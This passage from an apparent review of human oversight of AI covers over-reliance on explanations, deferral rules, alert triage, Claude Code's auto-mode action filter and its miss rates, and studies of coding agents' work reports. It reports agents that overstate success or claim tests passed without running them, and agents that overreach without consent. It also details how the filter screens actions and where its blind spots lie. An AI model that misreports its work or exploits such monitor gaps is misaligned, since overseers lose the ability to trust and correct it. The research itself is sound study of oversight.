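F_wrong = ½ × [1 + (agreement − accuracy) ÷ (1 − *p*)]

where F_wrong is the follow rate on wrong recommendations and *p* is the AI's accuracy, here 0.70. For the control group this is ½ × (1 + 0.12 ÷ 0.30), or 70%. For the agent group it is ½ × (1 + 0.26 ÷ 0.30), or about 93%. The error-catching rate therefore fell from about 30% to 7%. It was between 13% and 15% in the other three groups.

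Over ten cases, the average person in the control group accepted 5.3 of the seven right recommendations and rejected 0.9 of the three wrong ones. With the agent, the average person accepted 6.1 and rejected 0.2. The gain and the loss nearly cancelled out, so accuracy hardly changed. If the AI had been right only 60% of the time and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 57% without explanations and 55% with the agent.

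He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an *illusion of explanatory depth*, a feeling of understanding something better than they do. People who rated their understanding or their trust in the AI more highly tended to over-rely on it more. But the researchers didn't manipulate this feeling, so they can't show that it caused the over-reliance.

They also compared the three inputs people named as most important with the SHAP ranking. The match was significantly worse in the agent group than in the other groups that received explanations. The researchers take this to mean that the agent group understood the AI less well. But they had asked people what influenced their own decisions, so someone who understood the AI and disagreed with it would also score badly. Since the agent group agreed with the AI about as often as any other group, it seems more likely that many accepted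 the AI's recommendations without adopting its reasons.

The long sessions don't fit easily with the idea that people over-rely on AI because they make too little effort. People may have put their effort into reading rather than checking. Those in the chat groups had to view at least two kinds of explanation per case, and none of the tools could show whether an applicant would repay the loan. They may also have spent part of the extra time waiting, because the agent called the language model an average of 13 times per application.

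The results for the agent are less certain than those for the other explanation groups. The researchers registered their hypotheses and planned samples before collecting data, but added the agent condition later as a follow-up. Relative self-reliance was significantly lower with the agent than with the dashboard or no explanation, but did not differ significantly between the agent and the two simpler chats. The evidence that explanations of any kind increased over-reliance is therefore stronger than the evidence that the language model made it worse. Each person also saw only three wrong recommendations, and the participants were not loan officers, who might have been harder to sway.

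Simpler conversation had one benefit, which was that people corrected more of their initial mistakes when the AI was right. The control group switched to the correct answer in 35% of these cases, compared with 60% for the group that chatted through ready-made questions, the only group with a significant improvement on this measure. Directing people to their own reasons did not significantly change trust or reliance compared with the ordinary chat.

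### A chat interface for bleeding risk

Clinicians have tried GutGPT, a chat interface developed largely at Yale, in simulated emergencies involving bleeding in the upper digestive tract. It reports the risk estimated by a separate prediction model and uses clinical guidelines to answer questions about treatment. One of the first decisions in these cases is whether a patient's risk is low enough to go home. Wrongly rating a patient as low risk could be dangerous, because some patients deteriorate quickly.

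Chan, You and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Usability of GutGPT*, randomly assigned doctors and medical students to work through simulated cases with a dashboard of the model's predictions and either GutGPT or a search engine. Preliminary results were mixed on whether GutGPT made participants more willing to accept the technology, but their performance in the simulations suggested that it improved their command of the subject.

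Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues (2024) report in *Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support* that the chat interface made the system easier to use and that answers with citations increased trust. They had restricted GutGPT to the risk model and the guidelines to reduce the chance of invented answers, a more cautious choice than XAgent's. Clinicians can check a citation, but it can raise trust even if no one opens it. GutGPT can also quote a guideline correctly when the risk model's estimate for the patient is wrong.

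In interviews, participants described the system as a team member they used to confirm their first impressions and to help with borderline decisions. Confirmation is useful when the clinician and the model reach the same answer for different reasons. If both missed the same warning sign, a fluent second opinion makes the mistake harder to notice. Measures of ease of use and trust don't show how often this happens, and the loan experiment suggests that both can rise while people catch fewer errors.

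Clinical evidence on such systems is still scarce. KeAi's *Clinical trials on AI language model use in digestive healthcare* (2026) describes a review that found 14 randomised trials of language models in digestive disease worldwide, ten of which were still under way.

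## Filters that decide which AI outputs a person sees

A filter spares the decision-maker from reading every recommendation. The added risk depends on how the filter chooses which outputs to pass, block or refer to a person.

### When a case should go to a person

The basic rule compares two costs. Let *q* be the probability that the advising model's output is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong output and *c* the cost of a review. The filter should send the case to a person if

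*q* × *L* > *c*

If a wrongly approved loan costs a bank €4,000 on average and a review costs €40, the filter should send an approval for review whenever it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong. If the average loss were €400, the threshold would be 10%. A level of confidence that is enough for a small loan can therefore be too low for a large one.

This version of the rule assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, a review prevents less harm, and the threshold for the larger loan rises from 1% to about 1.7%. Reviewers can also overturn correct outputs. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) illustrates this with a mathematical model of security analysts who recognise 90% of real attacks. When the analysts review all alerts instead of 12% of them, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%. But the share of attacks detected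 also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analysts dismiss more real attacks when they review more alerts.

In 1970 C. K. Chow studied classifiers that could decline to answer for a fixed penalty. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) explains that if the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for declining, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 1 − *c* confident. If the penalty for declining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the classifier needs to be at least 90% confident. A related approach limits the share of cases that the classifier may decline, which suits a bank whose officers can read only 50 files a day.

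Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every case sent to a reviewer and doesn't account for how good the reviewer is at each kind of case. If the model is 70% confident and the officer is right in only 60% of similar cases, sending the case to the officer makes an error more likely. Research on *learning to defer* therefore uses past decisions to estimate where the person does better than the model. Training can also focus the model on the cases that the person handles badly.

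CoDoC, a system that Google DeepMind (2023) presented, applies this idea to medical images. It works alongside an existing diagnostic model and learns at which confidence scores that model is more reliable than the clinicians. It learns this from past cases, using the model's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for each. For a new case, it either accepts the model's result or defers to the clinicians.

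On British breast-screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual procedure, in which two people read each scan, without missing more cancers. It would also have cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives with three of the five commercial models tested. These results come from past cases in which clinicians had read every scan, so they can't show how well clinicians would do if they read only the scans CoDoC referred to them.

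More recent work has extended the approach to other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for diagnosing liver scarring that reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model at diagnosing early scarring, which is a reason to divide cases between them.

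### Alert fatigue

Many hospitals have software that gives clinicians too many warnings. When people receive a stream of mostly false or trivial warnings, they pay less attention, which is called *alert fatigue*. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, clinicians override a median of 87% of warnings about drug interactions, with rates ranging from 49% to 96% across health systems. One large medical centre introduced a system that produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts.

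A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may be a justified response to a duplicate message or a known exception. At the medical centre, a clinician who judged every alert correctly would have overridden about 44 of the 48. A clinician who overrode 44 out of habit would have the same override rate, but might have dismissed the four alerts that mattered.

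Some evidence suggests that the volume of alerts itself causes the problem. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. But the study compared different nurses at one point in time and relied partly on their own reports. Studies of machine learning that suppresses unhelpful alerts have so far shown only that it is feasible, and each took place at a single site.

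### AI triage of security alerts

Security teams have gone further in letting software close alerts. *Carbon Filter* (2025) reports that a single customer of a security product can face tens of millions of alerts a day, and describes a filter that removes more than 82% of the false ones.

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) reports how such a filter performed at the security company Sophos. AACT predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert, based mainly on what analysts did with similar alerts in the recent and more distant past. It closes the alert if the predicted probability is below a threshold, which the company sets according to the miss rate it will accept. Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a miss rate of 1.36%. In all but two cases, the security events behind the missed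 alerts also triggered other alerts that AACT passed on.

Sophos can estimate the miss rate because it still sends analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed, drawn equally from every category. The sample also prevents AACT from learning from its own decisions. Without it, the company would learn of a wrongly closed alert only if it discovered the attack some other way. The estimate still depends on the analysts, and AACT learns from their mistakes too. AACT missed two events entirely, both because analysts had mislabelled alerts.

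A language model can investigate an alert instead of comparing it with earlier ones. It searches the surrounding records, then closes the alert or passes it to an analyst. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues tested five such designs on 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of them related to attacks. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

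The agents often treated an empty search as evidence of safety. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Asking an agent to review its own decision led to more errors. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong.

The researchers then split the work between agents. One gathers evidence and commits to a decision, and another challenges that decision without seeing the first agent's private reasoning. A separate judge resolves the dispute or asks for more evidence, and needs stronger grounds to close an alert than to pass it to analysts. This system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent analysts 18.4% of all alerts, or about 230, of which about 218 were related to attacks.

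The test was easy in one respect, because two detection rules had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A one-line program that forwarded every alert from those two rules would have done slightly better than the system. The researchers also designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts. The results therefore support the claim that a separate judge improves on self-review more strongly than the claim that the system would miss only 3% of attacks in a real company.

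*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found a similar weakness in a simulation of a very large company's network. A language model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw but also closed 31% to 44% of the attack cases. Canale then had a fixed policy send the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, and let the model close other alerts only if it was at least 90% confident. With these limits, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of what the model concluded, and Gemini 4, the model used, closed none of the 25 attacks it decided on. In three new simulations, it closed four. The restriction amounts to applying the deferral rule in advance, because the model never sees the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

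### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which writes software, runs commands and changes files for its user. By default it used to ask for approval before running a command or modifying a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with a filter, and it has been the default for new sessions on several subscription plans since August 2026. An action goes through up to four steps:

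1. *Allow-list.* Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules permit, and edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. *Fast check.* A language model looks at everything else, including system commands and web requests, and gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
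3. *Reasoned check.* If the fast check flags an action, the model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.
4. *Return to the person.* When the filter blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and the user takes over. If no user is present, the session ends.

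Anthropic describes an incident in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete a group of them. Auto mode would block this command because the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

The filter receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's comments or the results that its tools return. Anthropic removes the comments because the agent might justify a harmful action persuasively enough that the filter allows it. In a test, the filter was worse at catching overreaching actions when it also received the comments and tool results. It missed the fewest when it received only the commands, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

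Withholding this material makes some actions harder for the filter to assess. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the filter can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation, partly because the withheld tool results could also contain hostile instructions from outside.

### False stops and missed dangers

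Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached. The full filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overreaching ones. To see what these rates mean in use, suppose that 20 of 10,000 actions are dangerous:

| | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
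| Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Safe actions stopped (of 9,980) | 848 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions stopped (of 20) | 19 | 17 |
| Dangerous actions missed (of 20) | 1 | 3 |

With both checks, only 17 of the 57 stops are justified, or about 30%, even though the false-alarm rate is very low. Safe actions are so much more common than dangerous ones that mistakenly stopping a tiny share of them accounts for most of the stops. In auto mode, a false stop usually does little harm because the agent tries another route. But if false stops become frequent, frustrated users may turn a filter off or grant an agent broader permissions, as *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns.

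In this example, the reasoned check prevents about 800 false stops but lets through about two additional dangerous actions. Under the deferral rule, this is worthwhile only if a miss does less than about 400 times as much harm as a false stop. Deleting a scratch file easily meets that condition, but deleting a customer database probably doesn't.

The miss rate is also uncertain because, with only 52 actions, the result fits a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they can't include overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that outside testers have found miss rates as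 high as 81%.

Permission is hard to judge because people rarely say what an agent may not do. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code never overreached in a set of harmless tasks that included a statement about consent. When the researchers removed the statement, Claude Code overreached in 17.1% of the tasks.

### People and the filter compared

Whether a filter that misses 17% of dangerous actions is a good replacement for a human reviewer depends on how many of those actions the reviewer would catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often people catch them. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

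The testers stopped 13.6% of the planted commands (143 of 1,053), while auto mode stopped 89% (937) of the same commands. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A decline like this is expected when almost every request is harmless. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code. They had less to lose than a developer whose project was at risk, which may have made them less careful. They also knew they were taking part in an evaluation, though not what it measured, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the filter, so the results show which stopped more dangerous commands but not which was better at telling them from safe ones. Still, to match the filter, developers would have to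 be several times more careful with their own code than the testers were.

Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose which mode to use, the two groups may have been doing different work, and a language model judged how harmful each action was.

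People seem to pay attention when a request is worth reviewing. Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Much of this difference may be because most individual commands are harmless, so fewer of them should be rejected.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and some customers already do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company article about customers, describes an engineer at the software firm Gusto who checks every action by hand when working on live infrastructure. Engineers at two other companies do not let the filter decide on messages to other people. All of these engineers are raising *L* in the deferral rule for the cases where they would find a mistake hardest to undo.

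### When the filter makes the same mistakes

People often estimate how many errors will get past a filter by multiplying the advising model's error rate by the share of errors the filter misses. If the model errs in 10% of cases and the filter misses 20% of errors, then errors get past the filter in 2% of all cases. This estimate holds only if the filter catches this model's errors as well as it caught the errors in its test.

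Suppose instead that the filter can't detect half of the advising model's errors, perhaps because both models learned the same false belief from similar data. That half, 5% of all cases, gets through untouched. The filter catches 80% of the other half and misses another 1%. In total 6% slip through, three times the expected number. In general, if *e* is the advising model's error rate, *b* the share of its errors that the filter can't detect and *m* the filter's miss rate on the rest,

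errors that slip through = *e* × [*b* + (1 − *b*) × *m*]

Even a filter that caught all the other errors (*m* = 0) would let 5% through here. So improving the filter on errors it can already detect helps little once *b* is large.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how often language models share mistakes. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the researchers needed a measure that allows for this. They started from an existing one, error consistency:

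*k* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time, and both would be wrong on 1% of questions. If they actually agree 91% of the time, *k* is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions. The researchers refined the measure so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement and it accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

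Researchers measured how similar 130 models' mistakes were, comparing each model with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Qwen model scored 41%. The study measured similarity with multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't show how far coding agents and their filters share errors.

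Other studies support the general finding. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more errors, as do models with the same developer or underlying architecture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

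A company that checks one model with another from the same developer should therefore measure how often the checker misses errors that the advising model actually makes. Anthropic did this with 52 actions, all taken by Claude, so the 17% miss rate already includes the effect of any weaknesses the two models share, except those that people also failed to notice.

People and models can share weaknesses too. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode missed 116 commands. The testers stopped only 6 of these (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode stopped. Having the testers review everything that the filter passed would have raised the total number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

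A check can be made more independent without using a different model. In the security study by Tsegai and colleagues, the judge used the same underlying model as the agent it checked, but it worked separately and weighed the evidence against a challenge. It corrected 31 wrong decisions without overturning a right one.

### Filters that act for the user

The filters described so far serve an organisation or an agent's developer. A filter can also work for an individual against a system that someone else controls, such as the recommendation algorithm that orders a social media feed. Here the algorithm is the advising model, and placing a post near the top is in effect a recommendation to read it.

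*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested such a filter on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they read. The extension didn't need X's permission, and the news service EurekAlert! compares it to an ad blocker.

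An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), explains the method. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as polarising. The extension moved these posts far down the feed in one experiment and added more of them in a parallel one. Control groups kept their normal feeds. After three days without changes, the reordering ran for a week.

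People who had seen fewer polarising posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People also reported less anger and sadness while reading the calmer feed, but this difference was gone by the final survey.

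Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no such effect. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) notes that Meta, which owns both platforms, funded and took part in that research. The experiments also tested different changes, such as showing posts in chronological order, which doesn't single out hostile posts.

About 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X. An unobtrusive filter suits people who want a calmer feed, but they are also unlikely to notice when it makes mistakes or favours someone else's interests. The same extension made people's feelings colder when the researchers reversed its setting. The participants had agreed to take part, but the researchers had chosen which posts to move. Someone who installs such a filter for everyday use would need a way to see which posts it has moved down. The extension left those posts in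 the feed for anyone who scrolled far enough.

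## Summaries of what an AI agent has done

A filter such as auto mode checks an agent's actions one at a time while the agent is working. Afterwards, someone still has to decide whether to accept the finished work, often based on a summary. The agent may write the summary, or a separate explainer may write it from the agent's trace.

### What a trace contains

An agent that uses a web browser usually starts with a plan and then repeats a cycle. It receives a description of the current page, writes what it intends to do next, and clicks, types or searches. The trace records all of this, often with screenshots. A coding agent's trace has file edits and commands instead of clicks. The agent writes the plan and the comments, which can be wrong about what happened. The surrounding software logs the actions and their results automatically, so that part of the trace is better evidence.

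Traces soon become too long to read. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents and found a median of 59 actions per session. Much of a trace is also irrelevant to the result. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) labelled every step in 96 web-agent traces and found that only a quarter of the steps helped to show how the agent reached its answer. The rest included scrolling, failed clicks and abandoned searches.

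An explainer summarizes an agent's work by choosing which steps to keep and describing them in fewer words. Some explainers also link each statement to the step it describes. An error can drop out of the summary at any of these stages. The line "added the items to the basket" may cover a dozen actions, one of which failed, but a summary that listed all twelve would be almost as tiring to read as the trace. If the explainer relies on the agent's own comments, it also repeats any mistakes in them.

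A better display makes a trace easier to search. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, had eight people answer questions about traces, such as how long an agent had spent on each activity. With a display that visually separated the types of action, people took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%. The answers were all in the trace, but to judge whether an agent's work is right, a person also has to compare the trace with the task and the outside world.

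### Small errors in a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people make that judgement. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. All three studies used Magentic-UI, a web agent that several of the researchers had helped to build. It shows the agent's plan, a description of every action, short summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

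In the first study, people had the agent do three tasks at once: put a pizza in an online basket, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. People could correct the agent as it worked, but the final result was still wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza order, five of ten at the recipe list and ten of twelve at the aquarium calculation.

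The errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three people noticed, but none got the correct answer. In the pizza task, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

People complained that the text was long and repetitive, and some didn't follow up on their doubts. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Others changed their minds about what they wanted, or settled for less. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and called this "probably good enough".

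### Flowchart, citation and specification

For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand:

- A *flowchart* shows the agent's main actions as boxes, in order.
- A *citation* summary is a short paragraph that justifies the answer, with underlined phrases that open the relevant screenshots.
- A *specification* lists what must be true for the answer to be correct, with a tick beside each requirement that the agent met. It also lists the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying a museum membership doesn't want guest passes.

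The flowchart and the specification also linked to screenshots, and the full trace was always available. Each person judged three finished tasks with each design, and the agent's answer was wrong in two of the three. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
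| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

The specification did best but took longest. The comparison is only suggestive, because each design was tested on different tasks and the errors shown with the specification may have been easier to spot.

When people accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But a sensible process shows only that the agent attempted the right steps. In the aquarium example, it makes sense to look up the prices, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the annual passes, even if one of the prices is a guess. A flowchart draws attention to the sound sequence of steps and away from the step that went wrong. Merely seeing evidence could also persuade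 people. One person approved a wrong answer because they could see the information they would have relied on themselves.

Because the specification left out the agent's process, some people found it disconnected from what the agent had done. They consulted the full trace eight times when using the specification, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary. Knowing the process also helped some people find errors, for instance when they saw that the agent had never checked one of the criteria.

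### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

In the third study, the researchers attached a specification to the trace, so that clicking on a requirement took the reader to the relevant step. A green tick marked a requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark one whose status was unknown, and a red cross one that the evidence contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

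The researchers report the differences as *Hedges' g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely results are spread:

g = (average with new display − average with old display) ÷ pooled standard deviation × *J*

The factor *J* is slightly below 1 and corrects for the fact that effect sizes tend to be overestimated in small samples. When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new display and 270.8 with the old one. The pooled standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds and *J* about 0.97, so g is (229.6 − 270.8) ÷ 61.7 × 0.97, or −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

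| Outcome | Old display | New display | g | 95% confidence interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

According to the published averages, people rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display only because people rejected none of the right answers, compared with two with the old one. With the new display, people who missed an error also felt surer of their judgement.

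The sample was too small to estimate any of these effects precisely. The interval for time includes zero, and the interval for accuracy ranges from a moderate decline to a large improvement. Each display was tested on only 24 wrong answers, far fewer than the roughly 150 needed to reliably detect even a 15-point change in error-catching. The time comparison is also limited because it covers only the cases in which people found the error, and these may have involved different people and different errors under each display.

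The green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. In both studies the researchers marked requirements according to the trace, so they ticked any that it wrongly recorded as met. An automated explainer that relied on the trace would make the same mistake. It could also add new errors, which these studies couldn't show because their summaries were made by hand.

### What agents write about their own work

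In everyday use, the agent often writes the summary itself in its final message to the user. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these summaries with the logged actions and with the plans the agents had stated earlier. On average, a summary mentioned about one action in eleven. When a language model was used to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the summary alone, it scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

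The first figure makes the reports look less complete than they were. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so a sentence such as "I updated all six test files" would count as covering one action, and a typical report made only four claims about a session of 59 actions. A more useful finding is that reports were almost as sparse when all went well as when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The difference was only 1.6 percentage points, so a sparse report is a weak sign that something went wrong.

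The researchers also tested whether reports drift towards the plan when the agent departs from it. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

repair index = (share of the report's sequence found in the plan) − (share found in the log)

where the steps must appear in the same order but needn't be adjacent. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but only reads and edits. If it reports all three steps, the plan contains the whole report and the log contains two-thirds of it, so the index is 1 − ⅔, or about 0.33. Across 2,327 sessions the median was zero, but the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55.

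Part of this rise comes from the formula itself. If the log contains every planned step in order, it also contains anything the report shares with the plan, so the index can't be positive whatever the agent writes. The result is consistent with agents reporting what they had meant to do, but the correlation makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is.

The study doesn't establish how often reports are false, because its automated check of the claims agreed poorly with a human reader. The human reader did find clear cases of false reports, including one in which an agent reported that all tests passed when it had searched the text of the test files but never run them.

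In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports by hand and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the record supported. Of 339 claims that agents retracted or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the work. Agents also made simple counting errors, as when one added four to-do files to a folder of six and reported a new total of 14.

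A separate model can catch many of these errors. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the trace. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same underlying model found only 60% of the unfaithful claims when the researchers just asked it to find them. The detector was sometimes stricter than the human annotators. For example, it flagged a statement that an installation had created a particular file, because the agent hadn't checked that the file existed. Such installations normally create it.

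False reports may also make up a growing share of agents' failures. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 16,118 times that developers objected to something an agent had done, and 23% of these involved an inaccurate report. Such objections became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew. Because these figures count only objections, they exclude false reports that developers believed.

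### Linking an answer to live evidence

Zhang and colleagues' system, HANSEL, shows people the web pages that an agent's answer depends on instead of describing what the agent did. A separate language model selects those pages after reading the task, the answer and the agent's trace. HANSEL then opens the pages live, repeats the agent's searches and filters to restore what the agent saw, and highlights the relevant parts in red. If an agent looked for the cheapest student apartment in Highland Park instead of Detroit, HANSEL highlights the wrong location at the top of the page. The person can correct it there and see the new results.

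In the 96 labelled traces, the model found 86% of the relevant pages, and 80% of the pages it selected were relevant. It cut the average number of pages from about five to just over two. An answer with no supporting page also stands out. In one task, an agent named a wheelchair-accessible bar from general knowledge, so HANSEL would have had no evidence to show.

Fourteen people each did eight tasks, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary display that showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both displays included the full trace. The agent's answer was wrong in half of the tasks, and people had to submit the correct answer.

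| | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when people answered correctly | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89%) | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (61%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

People also reported less effort with HANSEL. The savings in time and effort were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Confidence rose significantly, and some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct. The pattern was much the same in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, and the HANSEL study was nearly as small. Its participants also knew that a researcher was watching, which may have made them more careful than they would be at home.

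### The same basket in each kind of summary

A summary's accuracy depends on where it gets its information. In the pizza order, if the fries never reached the basket but the agent's log still reported three items, a summary based on the log would be wrong, even though a screenshot would show only two items.

| What the person sees | What it shows about the basket | Whether the error is visible |
|---|---|---|
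| Agent's final report | "Your basket contains three items" | No |
| Full trace | A log entry reporting three items, and the screenshot | Only to someone who finds the screenshot and counts |
| Flowchart | Boxes for adding the pizza, the puffs and the fries | Not in the boxes, only in a linked screenshot |
| Citation summary | "Three items", underlined | Only to someone who clicks and counts |
| Specification based on the log | A green tick beside "All three items are in the basket" | Only to someone who checks despite the tick |
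| Specification based on the screenshot | A red cross beside the same requirement | Yes |
| HANSEL | The basket page, with its contents highlighted | Probably, if HANSEL selects and restores the page correctly |

The two specifications look alike, but only one tests the agent's claim against a record that the agent didn't write, instead of repeating the claim. A detector that compares the report with the trace would also need the screenshot, because the log matches the report.

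HANSEL is particularly weak here because it restores a page by repeating the agent's actions. If the fries failed to load during the agent's run but went into the basket during the replay, the live page would show three items and hide the original error. For tasks that change something, such as orders or payments, a saved picture of the final state may be better evidence than a live page.

### What developers check in practice

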